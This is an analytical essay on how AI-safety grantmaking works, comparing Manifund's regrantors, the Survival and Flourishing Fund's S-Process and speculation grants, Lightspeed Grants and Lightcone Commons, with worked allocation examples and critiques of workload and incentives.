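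It is hard to say how much of this the $7,200 caused. Long was already well known in his field and had begun the paper with Perez, so he might well have finished it and founded Eleos anyway. Becker can more plausibly take credit for Long seeking any funding at all, which he says was his doing. A funder that only reads applications would not have received one from Long. Becker was less excited about Long's work with Sebo because it involved no experiments. But a year later, *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) set out the case for Eleos's subject. It argued that there is a realistic possibility of some AI systems being conscious in the near future, and that AI companies have a responsibility to act on it. This fits Manifund's advice to "fund people, not projects", since Becker seems to have been right about Long while underrating some of his work.

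### The first $100,000 against the last

Manifund argues for part-time grantmakers on the grounds that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional's last $100,000. If a professional has $10 million and funds the best applications first, the last $100,000 goes to something that only just seemed worth funding. A researcher with $100,000 can improve on that without being a better judge than the professional, just by knowing one or two better projects that the professional has not seen.

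The potential gain from finding such a project is large. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* considers moving $1 million from a project that just meets the funder's usual minimum to one that is either ten times or one and a half times as good. The first move gains the equivalent of $9 million and the second $500,000, an 18-fold difference. If exceptional projects exist and funders are missing them, many people searching could be worth more than a few people judging carefully. Parikh made a similar point when closing the Long-Term Future Fund. But nobody has directly compared part-timers' first grants with professionals' last ones, and a list of Manifund's successes can't show which approach is better unless it also includes the grants that achieved little.

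One objection to regranting is that people with demanding jobs will not spend enough time on it. As of June 2022, more than half of the Future Fund's regrantors had made no grants. Manifund's first cohort was slower than Chen had hoped, and three of the first ten people it announced for 2025 do not appear among that cycle's 146 grants. Becker gave away about $51,000 in eight grants in the second half of 2023. In an Effective Altruism Forum comment as joel_bkr, he guessed that this would have taken him 59 hours if he had not enjoyed it and chosen to spend longer. That is about seven hours per grant and ten hours a month, roughly twice the five hours a month that Manifund suggests.

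The 2025 cohort spent nearly all its money, so idle budgets were not a serious problem overall. But a few active regrantors gave much of it. The grants on Manifund's dashboard add up to about $450,000 from Nanda and $350,000 from Becker, together 40 percent of the cycle's total. This weakens the argument about the first $100,000, because much of the money was a regrantor's third or fourth $100,000. Becker expects a regrantor's returns to fall quickly, since a person with few leads will use the best ones first. Manifund tops up the budgets of successful regrantors, so it may be rewarding them for opportunities they have already used up. However, regrantors also meet new researchers, and Nanda meets many through his mentoring.

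A second worry is that regrantors fund people they know, which Manifund encourages to some extent. It told regrantors that good grants are often "local", and that it would rather see Hubinger fund researchers he mentors than the programme through which he mentors them. It reasoned that large funders could already see the programme but not its students. But a capable person with no connection to a regrantor is much less likely to hear from one. They can post a proposal on Manifund's site, but Becker guessed in his retrospective that regrantors found most funded projects elsewhere. Some former grantees have also become regrantors. They know what early funding is like, but they may keep the money within the same circle.

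Becker had expected his large professional network to be his main advantage, but only one of his eight grants came from asking people in it for recommendations, and only the grant to Long came from private knowledge he would have had anyway. He suspected that he needed more conversations in person, and that a fraction of $50,000 was too little for the kind of idea friends might otherwise have brought him, such as a new organization led by a talented person.

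The third objection is that regrantors may fund projects that other people had good reason to decline, since any one regrantor can approve a grant. If 13 regrantors each had an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly backing a particular project, the chance that at least one would back it is about 49 percent (1 − 0.95<sup>13</sup>). With 35 regrantors, it would be about 83 percent. The true risk for a typical project is probably much lower, because few regrantors look at each project and they can read one another's comments. But regrantors are also likely to see applications that better-informed funders have already rejected, a problem known as adverse selection.

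Becker looked for grants that were too small or politically awkward for other funders, and he believed that Open Philanthropy had more or less passed on two of the projects he supported. A large foundation might decline a good project to protect its reputation, or a bad one because it knows something the regrantor does not. The regrantor can ask why, but the foundation may not be willing to say. Nanda considered this problem when he gave $60,000 to a fellowship for bloggers writing about AI, and concluded that other funders had just overlooked it.

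Additional regrantors do not necessarily provide independent checks either. Several who commented on Becker's grants said they agreed with or deferred to his reasoning, much as Weinberg had followed Hubinger on Timaeus. This helps projects raise money quickly, but a project with five regrantors may have been evaluated independently by only one or two of them.

How much these objections matter depends on the size of the grant. About half of the grants in the 2025 cycle were for $5,000 or less, and paid for things like travel or a conference poster. Unless the project is harmful, a regrantor can lose at most a few thousand dollars on such a grant, and a committee's time could easily cost more than the mistakes it prevented. But the ten largest grants, all of $50,000 or more, accounted for about 43 percent of the money. At the 2023 launch, a commenter who had worked with the Long-Term Future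 Fund recommended its method of averaging votes. Chen agreed that voting made sense above some amount, perhaps $100,000, but preferred speed for grants below about $20,000. Individual regrantors made four grants of roughly $100,000 or more in the 2025 cycle. The case for letting one part-timer decide is considerably weaker for these grants, since a second opinion would cost little by comparison.

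### The 2026 round and regrantors who fund themselves

For 2026, Manifund asked donors for at least $2 million, enough to repeat the previous year's programme with 10 to 15 regrantors. With $5 million, it would give $200,000 each to 15 people who had already done well and $50,000 each to 20 others. It later listed 34 people it would like as regrantors, not all of whom had agreed, and said it hoped to give each $50,000 if it raised $2 million. Spreading the money this widely makes good use of each regrantor's first few ideas, but Becker's experience suggests it would produce more small research grants than new organizations unless several regrantors combined their budgets.

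As of the end of November 2026, no public total showed whether Manifund had reached even the lower figure. Becker's public account received about $98,000 that month, but the entry does not give the money's source or purpose.

Manifund also introduced self-funded regrantors, who give away at least $50,000 of their own money through the site. It had in mind employees of AI companies, some of whom had been good regrantors and had since become rich. Many of these employees keep their charitable money in donor-advised funds, accounts that usually pay only registered charities. Manifund acts as the fiscal sponsor so they can support an individual researcher or a group that has not registered yet. It also handles the agreements and transfers. It asks donors to its regranting programme to add 5 percent for its own costs.

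Self-funded regrantors can also lend to companies or invest in them, and any repayment or profit normally returns to their Manifund account for further giving. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already used Manifund this way, including for a $400,000 loan to the research lab Ink & Switch, which was well above a typical first grant.

Here the person choosing the grants is also the donor, so this is not regranting in the usual sense. These donors don't have to convince anyone else of their judgment to get a budget, although Manifund still reviews the grants. They have a stronger reason than other regrantors to be careful with the money, because it is theirs. They also add to the number of donors in a field that depends heavily on a few, a weakness that FTX's grantees discovered in 2022.

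But the wealth of the new and old donors may rise and fall together. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI lost 80 percent of their value within two years. He suspects Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI. If so, a crash could reduce the budgets of both regrantors and the larger funders their grantees hope to approach next.

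## How Lightspeed Grants and Lightcone Commons combine evaluators' rankings

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), Lightspeed Grants and Lightcone Commons all use the S-Process, a method between a committee and a group of independent regrantors. Several evaluators, whom SFF calls "Recommenders", study and discuss the same applications but do not vote on grants. Each evaluator states how much each project is worth, and software combines these valuations into one list of grants. The funders decide how much of their money to allocate according to each evaluator's valuations.

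### From valuations to grants

For each project, an evaluator draws a curve called a marginal value function. It shows how much good the evaluator expects the next dollar to do, given how much money the project already has. If a researcher needs $50,000 to live on for six months, the curve might stay high up to $50,000 and then drop almost to zero. For an organization that wants to hire ten people, the curve might fall slowly as funding rises to a million dollars or more.

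An algorithm then spends the evaluators' budgets a little at a time. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI and has taken part in four SFF rounds, describes everyone taking turns to give to the best opportunity they have left. As a project receives money, the evaluators who wanted to fund it value each additional dollar less, so they gradually move on to other projects.

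The S in "S-process" stands for "simulation". As the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explains, evaluators and funders can change their inputs and see which grants would result. The evaluators look at an early list of grants and choose what to discuss by approval voting, in which each person can back as many topics as they like. They then revise their curves until the last meeting ends, so a good argument can change the result, but the evaluators don't have to agree.

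Funders do something similar with the evaluators. A funder might let Alice allocate the first $1 million, then divide further money between Alice and Bob because Alice's next recommendations would probably be no better than Bob's first ones. The evaluators therefore compete for money to allocate, and they do not know how much they have won until the end. Even then, the funders can adjust the amounts or make their own grants. In the second half of 2023, for example, the process recommended $223,000 for a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to which Jaan Tallinn had already decided to give $1 million.

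A funder keeps much more control this way than by donating to the Long-Term Future Fund, whose managers chose the grants after receiving the money. But the funder has to decide which evaluators to trust, and that can be as hard as judging the projects.

### Two evaluators and three projects

Suppose two evaluators, Ana and Ben, have $40,000 each. Ana thinks the first dollar for project X would do 10 units of good, while Ben thinks it would do none. They have the opposite opinions of project Y. Both think the first dollar for project Z would do 6 units of good. For every $10,000 a project receives, the value of its next dollar falls by one unit for any evaluator who values the project.

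Ana funds X until another dollar for X is worth no more to her than the first dollar for Z. She reaches that point at $40,000, just as her budget runs out. Ben does the same with Y, so Z gets nothing, even though it is the only project they both wanted to fund.

| Project | First dollar: Ana / Ben | S-Process with $40,000 each | Averaged curves with $40,000 each | S-Process with $70,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
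| X | 10 / 0 | $40,000 | $28,000 | $60,000 |
| Y | 0 / 10 | $40,000 | $28,000 | $60,000 |
| Z | 6 / 6 | $0 | $24,000 | $20,000 |

An algorithm that averaged the two curves would start with Z, whose first dollar has an average value of 6, compared with 5 for X and Y. It would give Z $24,000 of the $80,000. The S-Process funds Z only when Ana and Ben have more money. With $70,000 each, they bring X and Y up to $60,000 apiece and each put $10,000 into Z. The next dollar is then worth 4 units in all three projects. Projects that everyone finds acceptable therefore do well when money is plentiful but are the first to lose funding when it is scarce.

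The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) deliberately favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, and warns that the results do not represent the group's average opinion. At the Long-Term Future Fund, a colleague's low score could get an application rejected, but under the S-Process Ben's low opinion of X does not affect how much Ana allocates to it. If he thinks X is harmful, he can try to persuade Ana or the funders. In 2023 he could also have asked SFF to mark the grant publicly as one he did not endorse, though no evaluator did so in that round.

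The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has since partly offset the influence of individual enthusiasm by adding a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", apparently an artificial evaluator whose valuations are the average of the real ones. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) attributes $82,000 of the $505,000 grant to the AI Futures Project, which wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, to this synthetic evaluator and $352,000 to one group of evaluators. In 2026 the synthetic evaluator accounted for about 16 percent of the money, so individual enthusiasm still determined most of the funding.

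The method also gives evaluators a reason to hide what they like. If Ana and Ben both love a project, they share its cost, but if Ben pretends to be indifferent, Ana pays for all of it and he can spend his whole budget on something else. Mowshowitz accepts that people could game the process to some extent, but thinks the others would notice, and says SFF is unusually good at shutting out anyone who tries. This seems more likely to work among a dozen people who meet and argue for months than on a platform that many funders can join and leave.

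### Lightspeed Grants in 2023

Lightcone Infrastructure opened Lightspeed Grants in June 2023 with a budget of $5 million and about five evaluators. It wanted the application to take one or two hours, and asked for little more than a plain description of the project and a very rough budget. Applicants would get a decision by around the start of August. Those who needed one sooner could ask for a "venture grant" from one of SFF's Speculators and hear within 14 days.

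The programme received about 600 requests totalling roughly $150 million, or $350 million at the maximum each applicant had asked for. Oliver Habryka, who ran the programme and was one of its evaluators, found $15 million to $20 million of grants that met the standard he had used at SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund. He guessed that he would have found another $5 million to $10 million with more time.

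Lightspeed recommended $9.62 million in grants, nearly double its original budget but only about half of what Habryka had already found. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists the grants, which went to 95 recipients in two tranches. The first was about $5.7 million for 68 recipients. The second, just under $4 million, topped up many of the earlier grants and added 27 recipients. Some recipients had already received speculation grants that covered part of the recommended amount, so not all of this money was new.

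The amounts ranged from $1,000 to $493,000, with a median of about $55,000. Many recipients were individual researchers, so the S-Process can produce grants the size beginners need. But Lightspeed also recommended $472,577 for the research group FAR AI and $197,659 for the Long-Term Future Fund, which would choose its own grantees.

SFF ran its own round at the same time, with different evaluators and many of the same applicants. The organizers settled the Lightspeed amounts first and entered them into SFF's calculation so that no applicant would receive too much by accident. For example, Lightspeed recommended $29,400 for Timaeus and SFF recommended $426,000. Projects that applied to both were judged by two independent sets of evaluators, although Tallinn was the largest funder of both rounds.

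The main round ran only slightly late. On July 29, Lightspeed told applicants to expect a decision around August 14 and the money by the end of the month, and it had sent at least some of the decision emails by August 8. Lightspeed was less reliable about its 14-day promise for fast grants. More than 200 people had asked for a fast grant while also entering the main round, and Lightspeed told them in the July 29 email, 23 days after applications closed, that the time for fast grants was over. One applicant heard nothing for months and asked in public. Habryka found that the August 8 email to him had bounced, and apologized.

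Lightcone had expected to run more rounds, and Habryka planned to set up a separate fast-grant programme for the next one. The second round never took place, and public accounts of Lightspeed do not explain why. The first round had not exhausted the supply of good applications, so money is a more likely obstacle. Tallinn, Lightspeed's main funder, was already paying for a similar process at SFF, and a second round would have needed more money from him or new donors.

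### Two hundred applications in 30 hours

In 2026 SFF had far more money than Lightspeed, but its evaluators had too little time. Applications for its main round closed on April 22. Evaluators received about 200 proposals, up from about 120 the year before. The organizers told them to expect around 30 hours of work, which is nine minutes per proposal if divided equally.

One evaluator, named only as Zach, wrote a critical post, *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), before the funders had decided on the grants. He was one of six evaluators in the Main Track, one of the SFF round's three groups. He writes that SFF asked them to spend an hour glancing at the top of each of 150 to 200 applications and scoring their interest in it, or about 20 seconds per application. They then had to evaluate at least 50. The remaining 29 hours would have allowed 35 minutes for each, not counting meetings.

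Zach thinks he did not read any application in full. The applications were very long, and evaluators often worked from AI summaries. The software had many bugs and sometimes deleted his notes. He also complains that most evaluators were new to the work, received little training and lacked information that professional grantmakers had. He thinks they paid too little attention to how soon applicants would run out of money and whether a larger foundation would fund them if SFF did not.

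Some of the curves did not represent what the evaluators believed, which is a more serious problem for the S-Process because its algorithm relies on them. One experienced evaluator had drawn curves in which money beyond $1.7 million had no value for any applicant. After Zach objected, the evaluator changed some of them. An evaluator who thought this story might be about him said the figure had made more sense in context, but he endorsed the rest of the post. Zach suspected that many evaluators had also misunderstood matching pledges, in which SFF promises money if a group raises some elsewhere. They learned the details of these pledges only at the end.

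He still thought the grants would be moderately good and would probably achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget. He also liked the basic idea of the S-Process but complained about how SFF had carried it out.

Ethan Ashkie, who runs SFC, the company that operates SFF's rounds, replied to him point by point:

| Zach's complaint | Ashkie's reply |
|---|---|
| The software regularly deleted changes to notes | The edit log showed one note reverted and three cut short, all recoverable |
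| Bugs made it impossible at first to skim every application | The known bug affected three proposals, and SFC fixed it within a day |
| AI gave the applications confusing names | Staff chose the short names by hand |
| Evaluators had no good way to divide the work | They could mark their interests and claim proposals to investigate |
| The form is too long | A shorter one would attract more low-effort applications |

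Ashkie agreed that the software did not always meet a high standard, and said the workload was the same as in 2025 apart from the 80 extra proposals to skim. His corrections about the complete edit log and quick repair make the process look less careless, but they don't address the main problem, which is that skimming 80 more proposals leaves less time to read the promising ones properly.

Mowshowitz thought Zach's specific criticisms were valid but still viewed SFF positively. He found the tools better than in earlier years and the opportunities much better. But he had always needed more than the nominal 30 hours, sometimes several times as many, and with more than 200 applications he felt that the process "was clearly breaking down". He already knew the method and many of the applicants, so a newcomer probably found it even harder. Both critics supported a competing system, and Mowshowitz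 had agreed to be a paid evaluator for it. Still, he has little obvious reason to exaggerate the number of applications, and his figure closely matches Ashkie's.

SFF published its recommendations on September 30, more than five months after applications closed. According to Manifund, it recommended 115 grants totaling $63.13 million, an average of about $550,000 each. If each of the 12 evaluators had worked the nominal 30 hours, they would have spent one hour for every $175,000. If they had worked three times as long, they would still have spent only one hour for every $58,000. Joel Becker estimated that he spent an hour for every $860 of his Manifund grants. Grants of half a million dollars should be checked more thoroughly than SFF's were.

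SFF had expected to recommend $14 million to $28 million, including $2 million to $4 million through a group of evaluators called the Freedom Track, but that track alone ended up with $31.22 million. An evaluator who expects to allocate $3 million has little reason to think hard about what a project would do with its second million, but with ten times the budget, that question matters a great deal. The S-Process can adjust instantly to a late change in the budget, but the evaluators may not have thought carefully enough about the value of larger grants.

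### How Lightcone Commons splits the bill

Habryka launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026, partly to keep the S-Process while removing some of the burdens on SFF's evaluators. Evaluators do not have to look at every application or attend meetings. Applicants can get full consideration without the speculation grant that SFF generally requires, and matching pledges get no special treatment. Anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year can join as a funder if Habryka is satisfied that they will keep applicants' information confidential.

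Lightcone Commons asks each evaluator and funder for a "funding order" instead of curves. The order lists which project should get money first, how much it should get before the next one becomes equally good, and so on. Funders can include evaluators in their order as well as projects. When two funders want to support the same thing, they split the cost in proportion to the total each is giving away in the round.

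Suppose funder A has $3 million and wants a project to have up to $100,000. Funder B has $1 million and wants it to have up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000 three to one, and B pays the rest alone.

| Part of the cost | A pays | B pays |
|---|---|---|
| First $100,000 | $75,000 | $25,000 |
| Next $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Total | $75,000 | $75,000 |

A and B pay the same amount even though A has three times as much money, because B wanted the project to receive more. Lightspeed's formula divided overlapping recommendations equally, so A would have paid $50,000 and B $100,000. Smaller donors pay less under the new rule. If a third funder arrives with $4 million and also wants the project to receive $100,000, A's share falls to $37,500 and B's total to $62,500. The software moves the money they save to the next projects in their rankings.

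The rule makes donors much less likely to wait for one another, because all the funders decide together and can see what the others would pay. When the round closes, they commit to sending the money within two months, and Lightcone Commons permanently bars anyone who fails to. But a funder can still save money by hiding its interest. If A left the project out of its ranking, B would have to choose between paying the full $150,000 and letting the project receive less.

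On the platform, one funder cannot block another's grant, and Lightcone refuses a grant only when it would go through Lightcone's own charity or company. The S-Process favors individual enthusiasm among evaluators, and the lack of vetoes extends this to funders.

Funders pay a 5 percent fee on top of each grant. Lightcone keeps 3 percent and the evaluator who recommended the grant gets 2 percent. Funders who move large amounts pay lower rates. If evaluators had directed all of a $45 million round at the full rate, they would have earned $900,000 in total, an average of $60,000 for each of the 15 people confirmed by November. The true figure is lower because of the discounts and because funders can also choose projects themselves.

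The fee gives evaluators a better reason to work long hours than influence alone gave SFF's evaluators, but it depends on how much money they attract, regardless of what the grants later achieve. An evaluator who tells funders what they already believe could earn more than one who finds an unusual project and argues for it. To address this, Lightcone lets funders read the evaluators' reasoning and watch recordings of their debates. It suggests that funders spend about 10 hours if they have no trusted evaluator yet, and 50 if they want to choose projects directly.

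The 15 evaluators include Mowshowitz, Habryka and Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund when it closed. They also include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Lowe Lundin, head of the Transformative AI Fund. Lightcone expects evaluators to spend at least 40 to 50 hours getting started and 20 to 30 hours on each quarterly round. This estimate is more realistic than SFF's 30 hours, and evaluators can spend the time on subjects they know.

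A project outside every evaluator's specialty may get no careful reader. As Habryka understands SFF's rules, at least one evaluator investigates every application. The S-Process treats a project that nobody has assigned a value the same as one that everybody thinks is worthless, so letting evaluators skip applications is riskiest for beginners with unusual ideas. Evaluators can also propose people who never applied, which may partly make up for skipped applications, though it would mostly help people they have heard of.

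Lightcone's staff read every application first and add star ratings, subject tags, and a score from Pangram, a tool for detecting AI-written text. One commenter asked whether this would make the staff a first round of evaluators. The staff cannot reject a project this way, but a busy evaluator will probably start with the projects they rated highly, so their taste could matter more than their formal role suggests.

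### The first round

At the launch, Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. Tallinn had offered $10 million if other funders matched it, and Dustin Moskovitz about $5 million. The Long-Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund planned to put in about $2 million each. By November 1, according to Manifund, Lightcone expected the total to be about $45 million.

The first publicly known grant was $275,000 to Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company. It announced the grant on November 1, 10 weeks after applications had closed and about a week after Lightcone had planned to finish. SFF's 2026 round had taken 23 weeks. Lightcone Commons has since announced that it has decided all of the round's grants, and it has published a report on them. The new rules appear to have produced decisions faster than SFF's, but the grants are too recent to show whether the rules also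 led to better choices of projects.

According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply* page, funders and evaluators decide whether to publish their choices, so outsiders may not be able to follow every grant the way they can at Manifund.

Other grant programmes can use the same system. For example, the Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* page takes applications for a fund sponsored by the nonprofit Ought and also enters them in the ordinary round. One form can therefore reach several funders, though a poor application may make a bad impression on all of them.

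When Habryka announced quarterly rounds, a commenter pointed out that some people would wait five months for a decision and called this slower than other major grantmakers. Habryka replied that the average wait would be closer to two months after the first round, and that he hoped to move to monthly rounds in early 2027 and cut the wait to two or three weeks. By November, Lightcone was aiming for monthly rounds and planned to close the second round in mid-December.

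Monthly rounds would help beginners, but they could bring back the workload problem. If each round took 20 to 30 hours, an evaluator would work five to seven hours a week all year, about as much as the part-time managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, who fell badly behind. The hours may be lower because each round would have fewer new applications, and evaluators can take breaks without holding up the others. For anyone who needs money sooner, Lightcone lets funders appoint "direct grantors", who can approve a grant on their own and recover the money from the next round if the project does well in it.

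## How speculation grants pay before the evaluation

SFF's speculation grants, the forerunner of Lightcone's direct grants, are for projects that can't wait months for an S-Process round. Any Speculator can approve a grant in as little as a week without anyone else's agreement. The project then goes through the next round. SFF deducts the advance from whatever the round recommends and replenishes the Speculator's budget according to the evaluators' opinion of the project.

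The wait that these grants are meant to cover has grown. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expects a round to take six to eight months. Its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists two rounds a year from 2020 to 2023, but SFF has since held only one main round a year. If the next round follows the same calendar, a group that missed the April 22, 2026 deadline by a day will get the evaluators' answer in about September 2027, 17 months later.

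### From 20 Speculators to 40

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) started making speculation grants in 2022 with about 20 volunteers. Its *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* lists 24 early grants totaling $1.7 million, with a note that individuals chose them and that they might not fit the fund's long-term vision.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was one of the first Speculators. In *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (Aaronson, 2022), he told readers that he had $200,000 to give away and wanted to hear about small, little-known charities. Readers had a week to send a pitch, which could be a single paragraph, and any charity he chose would then have to fill in SFF's full application. He did not plan to focus on AI risk, because other people at SFF already covered it, and he listed advanced mathematics and science teaching among his interests. SFF's list doesn't show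 who chose each grant, but it includes eight grants, totalling $190,000, to education programmes, mostly in mathematics.

The combined budget rose from $4 million to about $10 million while the number of Speculators stayed at about 20. By February 2025, according to SFF, both the money and the number of Speculators had doubled, so the average budget was still about $500,000, two and a half times the original. Jaan Tallinn or an SFF adviser picks the Speculators, and only 18 had agreed to let SFF publish their names.

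The advertised week is the fastest case, and SFF sets no deadline for a decision. A Speculator may wait until after the round's application deadline to see who else has applied. Most organizations receive the money within a month of approval. Applicants also have to complete the full application for the round, because the evaluators will need it later. A researcher without a charity must arrange a fiscal sponsor before applying. A group that has all this ready and quickly interests a Speculator can be paid far sooner than through a round. Others may wait months without knowing whether anyone is considering them.

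### What the grantee receives

Suppose a Speculator advances a group Y dollars and the next round recommends Z dollars for it. After the round, the group receives a further

max(0, Z − Y)

This means the difference if the recommendation is larger than the advance, and nothing otherwise. Either way, the group ends up with whichever of the two amounts is larger. These three cases come from the 2025 round:

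| Group | Advance (Y) | Recommendation (Z) | Further payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Ecosystem Development | $10,000 | $91,000 | $81,000 | $91,000 |
| Open Memetics Institute | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Secure AI Project | $520,000 | $383,000 | $0 | $520,000 |

The Secure AI Project keeps the extra $137,000. An advance can therefore only help a grantee financially, but SFF warns that a poor evaluation afterwards may hurt the reputations of both the grantee and the Speculator.

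SFF does not carry an overpayment forward to later rounds either. In 2024 the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute had an advance of $260,000, and the evaluators recommended $53,000. A year later it had a new advance of $235,000, and the evaluators recommended $85,000. Over the two rounds it was due $495,000, although the recommendations totaled $138,000. At least one Speculator evidently still thought the institute worth backing after the first evaluators disagreed.

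### How an impact future settles

SFF makes a non-binding record of each speculation grant, called an impact future, through which the evaluators' opinion affects the Speculator. The Speculator never receives any money, but when the future "settles" at the end of the round, SFF adds an amount to the Speculator's budget for recommending more grants.

SFF explains the calculation with the example of a Speculator called Alice, who has a budget of $200,000 and recommends a $50,000 grant to the Beta Institute. SFF immediately deducts the grant, leaving Alice with $150,000. In the next round, the evaluators estimate how much good each dollar to the institute does. If Alice is one of them, SFF removes her estimates from this calculation.

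SFF measures the value of the grant in "first dollars". The most valuable dollar that Tallinn grants in the round counts as $1, and every other dollar counts as less. In the example, the first $50,000 for the Beta Institute is worth $33,000 on this scale, so the average dollar of that $50,000 does 66 percent as much good as the best dollar in the round.

Tallinn then chooses a total amount for replenishing all the Speculators' budgets, or lets the S-Process choose it. SFF shares out this settlement budget in proportion to the value of the grants, using one multiplier for everyone:

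multiplier = settlement budget ÷ total value of all the grants in first dollars

If the settlement budget is three times the total value, the multiplier is 3. Alice's future settles at 3 × $33,000 = $99,000, and her new budget is

$200,000 − $50,000 + $99,000 = $249,000

Alice has gained $49,000, but her result depends as much on the multiplier as on the evaluators' opinion. With a multiplier of 1, the same grant would have left her with $183,000. She breaks even at about 1.5. The programme grows when Tallinn sets the settlement budget above the total advanced and shrinks when he sets it lower.

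A fixed settlement budget also makes Speculators compete. If all the grants in the example are worth $330,000 in first dollars and the settlement budget is $990,000, the multiplier is 3. If the other Speculators had chosen better projects, the total value might have been $495,000. The multiplier would then be 2, and Alice would end up with $216,000 for the same grant.

### Predicting the next evaluators

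To increase their budget, a Speculator has to predict what the next round's evaluators will value. This is a useful check on someone who can approve hundreds of thousands of dollars alone. But the evaluators usually judge the project within a few months, when it may have spent little of the money and produced few results, so they are judging much the same plan the Speculator saw. The process does not revisit the settlement if the project proves brilliant or wasteful years later.

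A Speculator also has less reason to back a project that the evaluators will take a long time to appreciate. SFF points out that Alice may spend her budget on things the S-Process is unlikely to value, as long as she accepts that her budget will shrink. Aaronson's plan to stay away from AI risk shows that some Speculators care about more than the size of their budgets. But over time, money will shift from Speculators who choose this way to those who share the evaluators' tastes.

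The scoring method also favours popular projects. Alice's score depends on the first $50,000 the institute receives, which is normally the most valuable part of its funding. A Speculator can therefore score well by advancing $10,000 to an organization that the evaluators are certain to like, even if it has plenty of money and would have applied anyway. The same $10,000 might let an unknown researcher start work months earlier, but the Speculator's score would be no higher for it.

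Harmful projects are a more serious problem. The formula limits how much a dollar can be worth but has no stated penalty for harm, so a harmful grant appears to cost the Speculator no more than a useless one. Suppose Alice is considering another $50,000 grant, with a 40 percent chance that the evaluators will value it at $45,000 in first dollars and a 60 percent chance that they will think it harmful and value it at nothing. With a multiplier of 3, she would get back 0.4 × $135,000 = $54,000 on average, so the grant would increase her expected budget even though it would probably do harm. Her conscience and concern for her reputation may well stop her from making it, and SFF might too.

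Five of the nine people whom SFF named as evaluators in 2025 were also on its public list of Speculators. Removing Alice's figures stops her from marking her own grant, but what she says in the meetings can still influence the other evaluators. Zvi Mowshowitz, an evaluator in 2024, writes in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024) that he was most confident when he had a signal that was hard to fake, such as a trusted person vouching for a project. Relying on such signals is sensible when time is limited, but if the trusted person is the Speculator who made the advance, the round partly repeats the judgement it is supposed to test.

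### The overpayments of 2023

The amounts that SFF advanced beyond its evaluators' recommendations roughly indicate how often SFF and the evaluators disagreed. The table below uses the groups listed in SFF's announcements and leaves out a separate grant from Tallinn to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

| Round | Advances shown | Amount above recommendations | Share | Groups overpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
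| Second half of 2023 | $3.7 million | $1.73 million | 47% | 7 of 12 |
| 2024 | $4.8 million | $0.85 million | 18% | 7 of 71 |
| 2025 | $7.7 million | $0.59 million | 8% | 7 of 82 |

In 2023 the largest advance was $885,000 to MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers. Lightspeed's evaluators recommended $297,818 for MATS, and SFF's evaluators later recommended an additional $48,000. The advance exceeded the combined $345,818 by about $539,000. This is a large disagreement, but much smaller than the 18-fold difference between the advance and SFF's recommendation alone.

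Orthogonal, an alignment research group, received an advance of $275,000. Lightspeed recommended $493,000 for it, in two instalments of $438,000 and $55,000, and SFF's evaluators recommended nothing. SFF's decision doesn't necessarily mean that the Speculator chose badly, because Lightspeed's evaluators thought Orthogonal deserved considerably more than the advance, and SFF's may have thought that Lightspeed's money was enough.

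Orthogonal was overpaid because of how the two programmes combined their grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) explains in its notes to the table that the advance replaced only the second instalment and any SFF recommendation. Orthogonal was therefore due $438,000 + $275,000 = $713,000, which was $220,000 more than the two groups of evaluators had recommended in total. If SFF had deducted the advance from the full $493,000 they recommended, Orthogonal would have received only that amount.

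An overpayment does not show that the money was wasted. In 2024, a different group of evaluators recommended $639,000 for MATS. In 2023, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy group, had an advance of $577,000, compared with $60,000 from Tallinn through SFF's process. It also got a recommendation of $769,000 from the other funder in that round, the Future of Life Institute, so the evaluators did not think it was a bad organization.

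For the same reason, the fall from 47 to 8 percent doesn't prove that Speculators became better at choosing. SFF's evaluators recommended $9.2 million in the second half of 2023, excluding Lightspeed's grants, and $34.3 million in 2025. With nearly four times as much money, evaluators can recommend more for a project without liking it any better, so fewer advances turn out too large. The number of small advances to organizations that later received a lot also grew.

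The amounts in the table are probably too low as well. The overpayments to the listed groups add up to SFF's published totals, which suggests the totals leave out groups that received an advance and then got no recommendation. In 2025 the evaluators considered about 120 proposals, and 88 appear in the final list. If nearly all of the other 30 or so received an advance of at least $10,000, Speculators paid out another $300,000 or more for work the round did not support. The amount could be much higher, since the typical advance that year was about $40,000.

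### From advance to entry ticket

In the second half of 2023, most of the groups in SFF's own round had no speculation grant. A year later, 71 of the 80 groups on the list had one. By then, SFF had begun to guarantee a place in the round only to applications with a speculation grant, which Mowshowitz says must be at least $10,000. The application form automatically requests one.

The grant sizes reflect this new purpose. In 2024, 21 of the 71 advances were for exactly $10,000. One went to the Tarbell Fellowship, which trains journalists to cover AI, and another to Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. Each then received a recommendation for more than $500,000 in the round, so probably neither urgently needed $10,000 while it waited. Such a grant costs Tallinn nothing extra if the applicant's eventual recommendation is at least that large, and an applicant who gets no recommendation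 keeps the $10,000 as a consolation. That may pay for a month or two of a new researcher's work.

Over 95 percent of the applications that evaluators considered in past rounds had a speculation grant. This figure covers only applications that reached the evaluators, so it doesn't measure an applicant's chance of getting a speculation grant. It would be just as high if Speculators had turned away nine applicants in ten.

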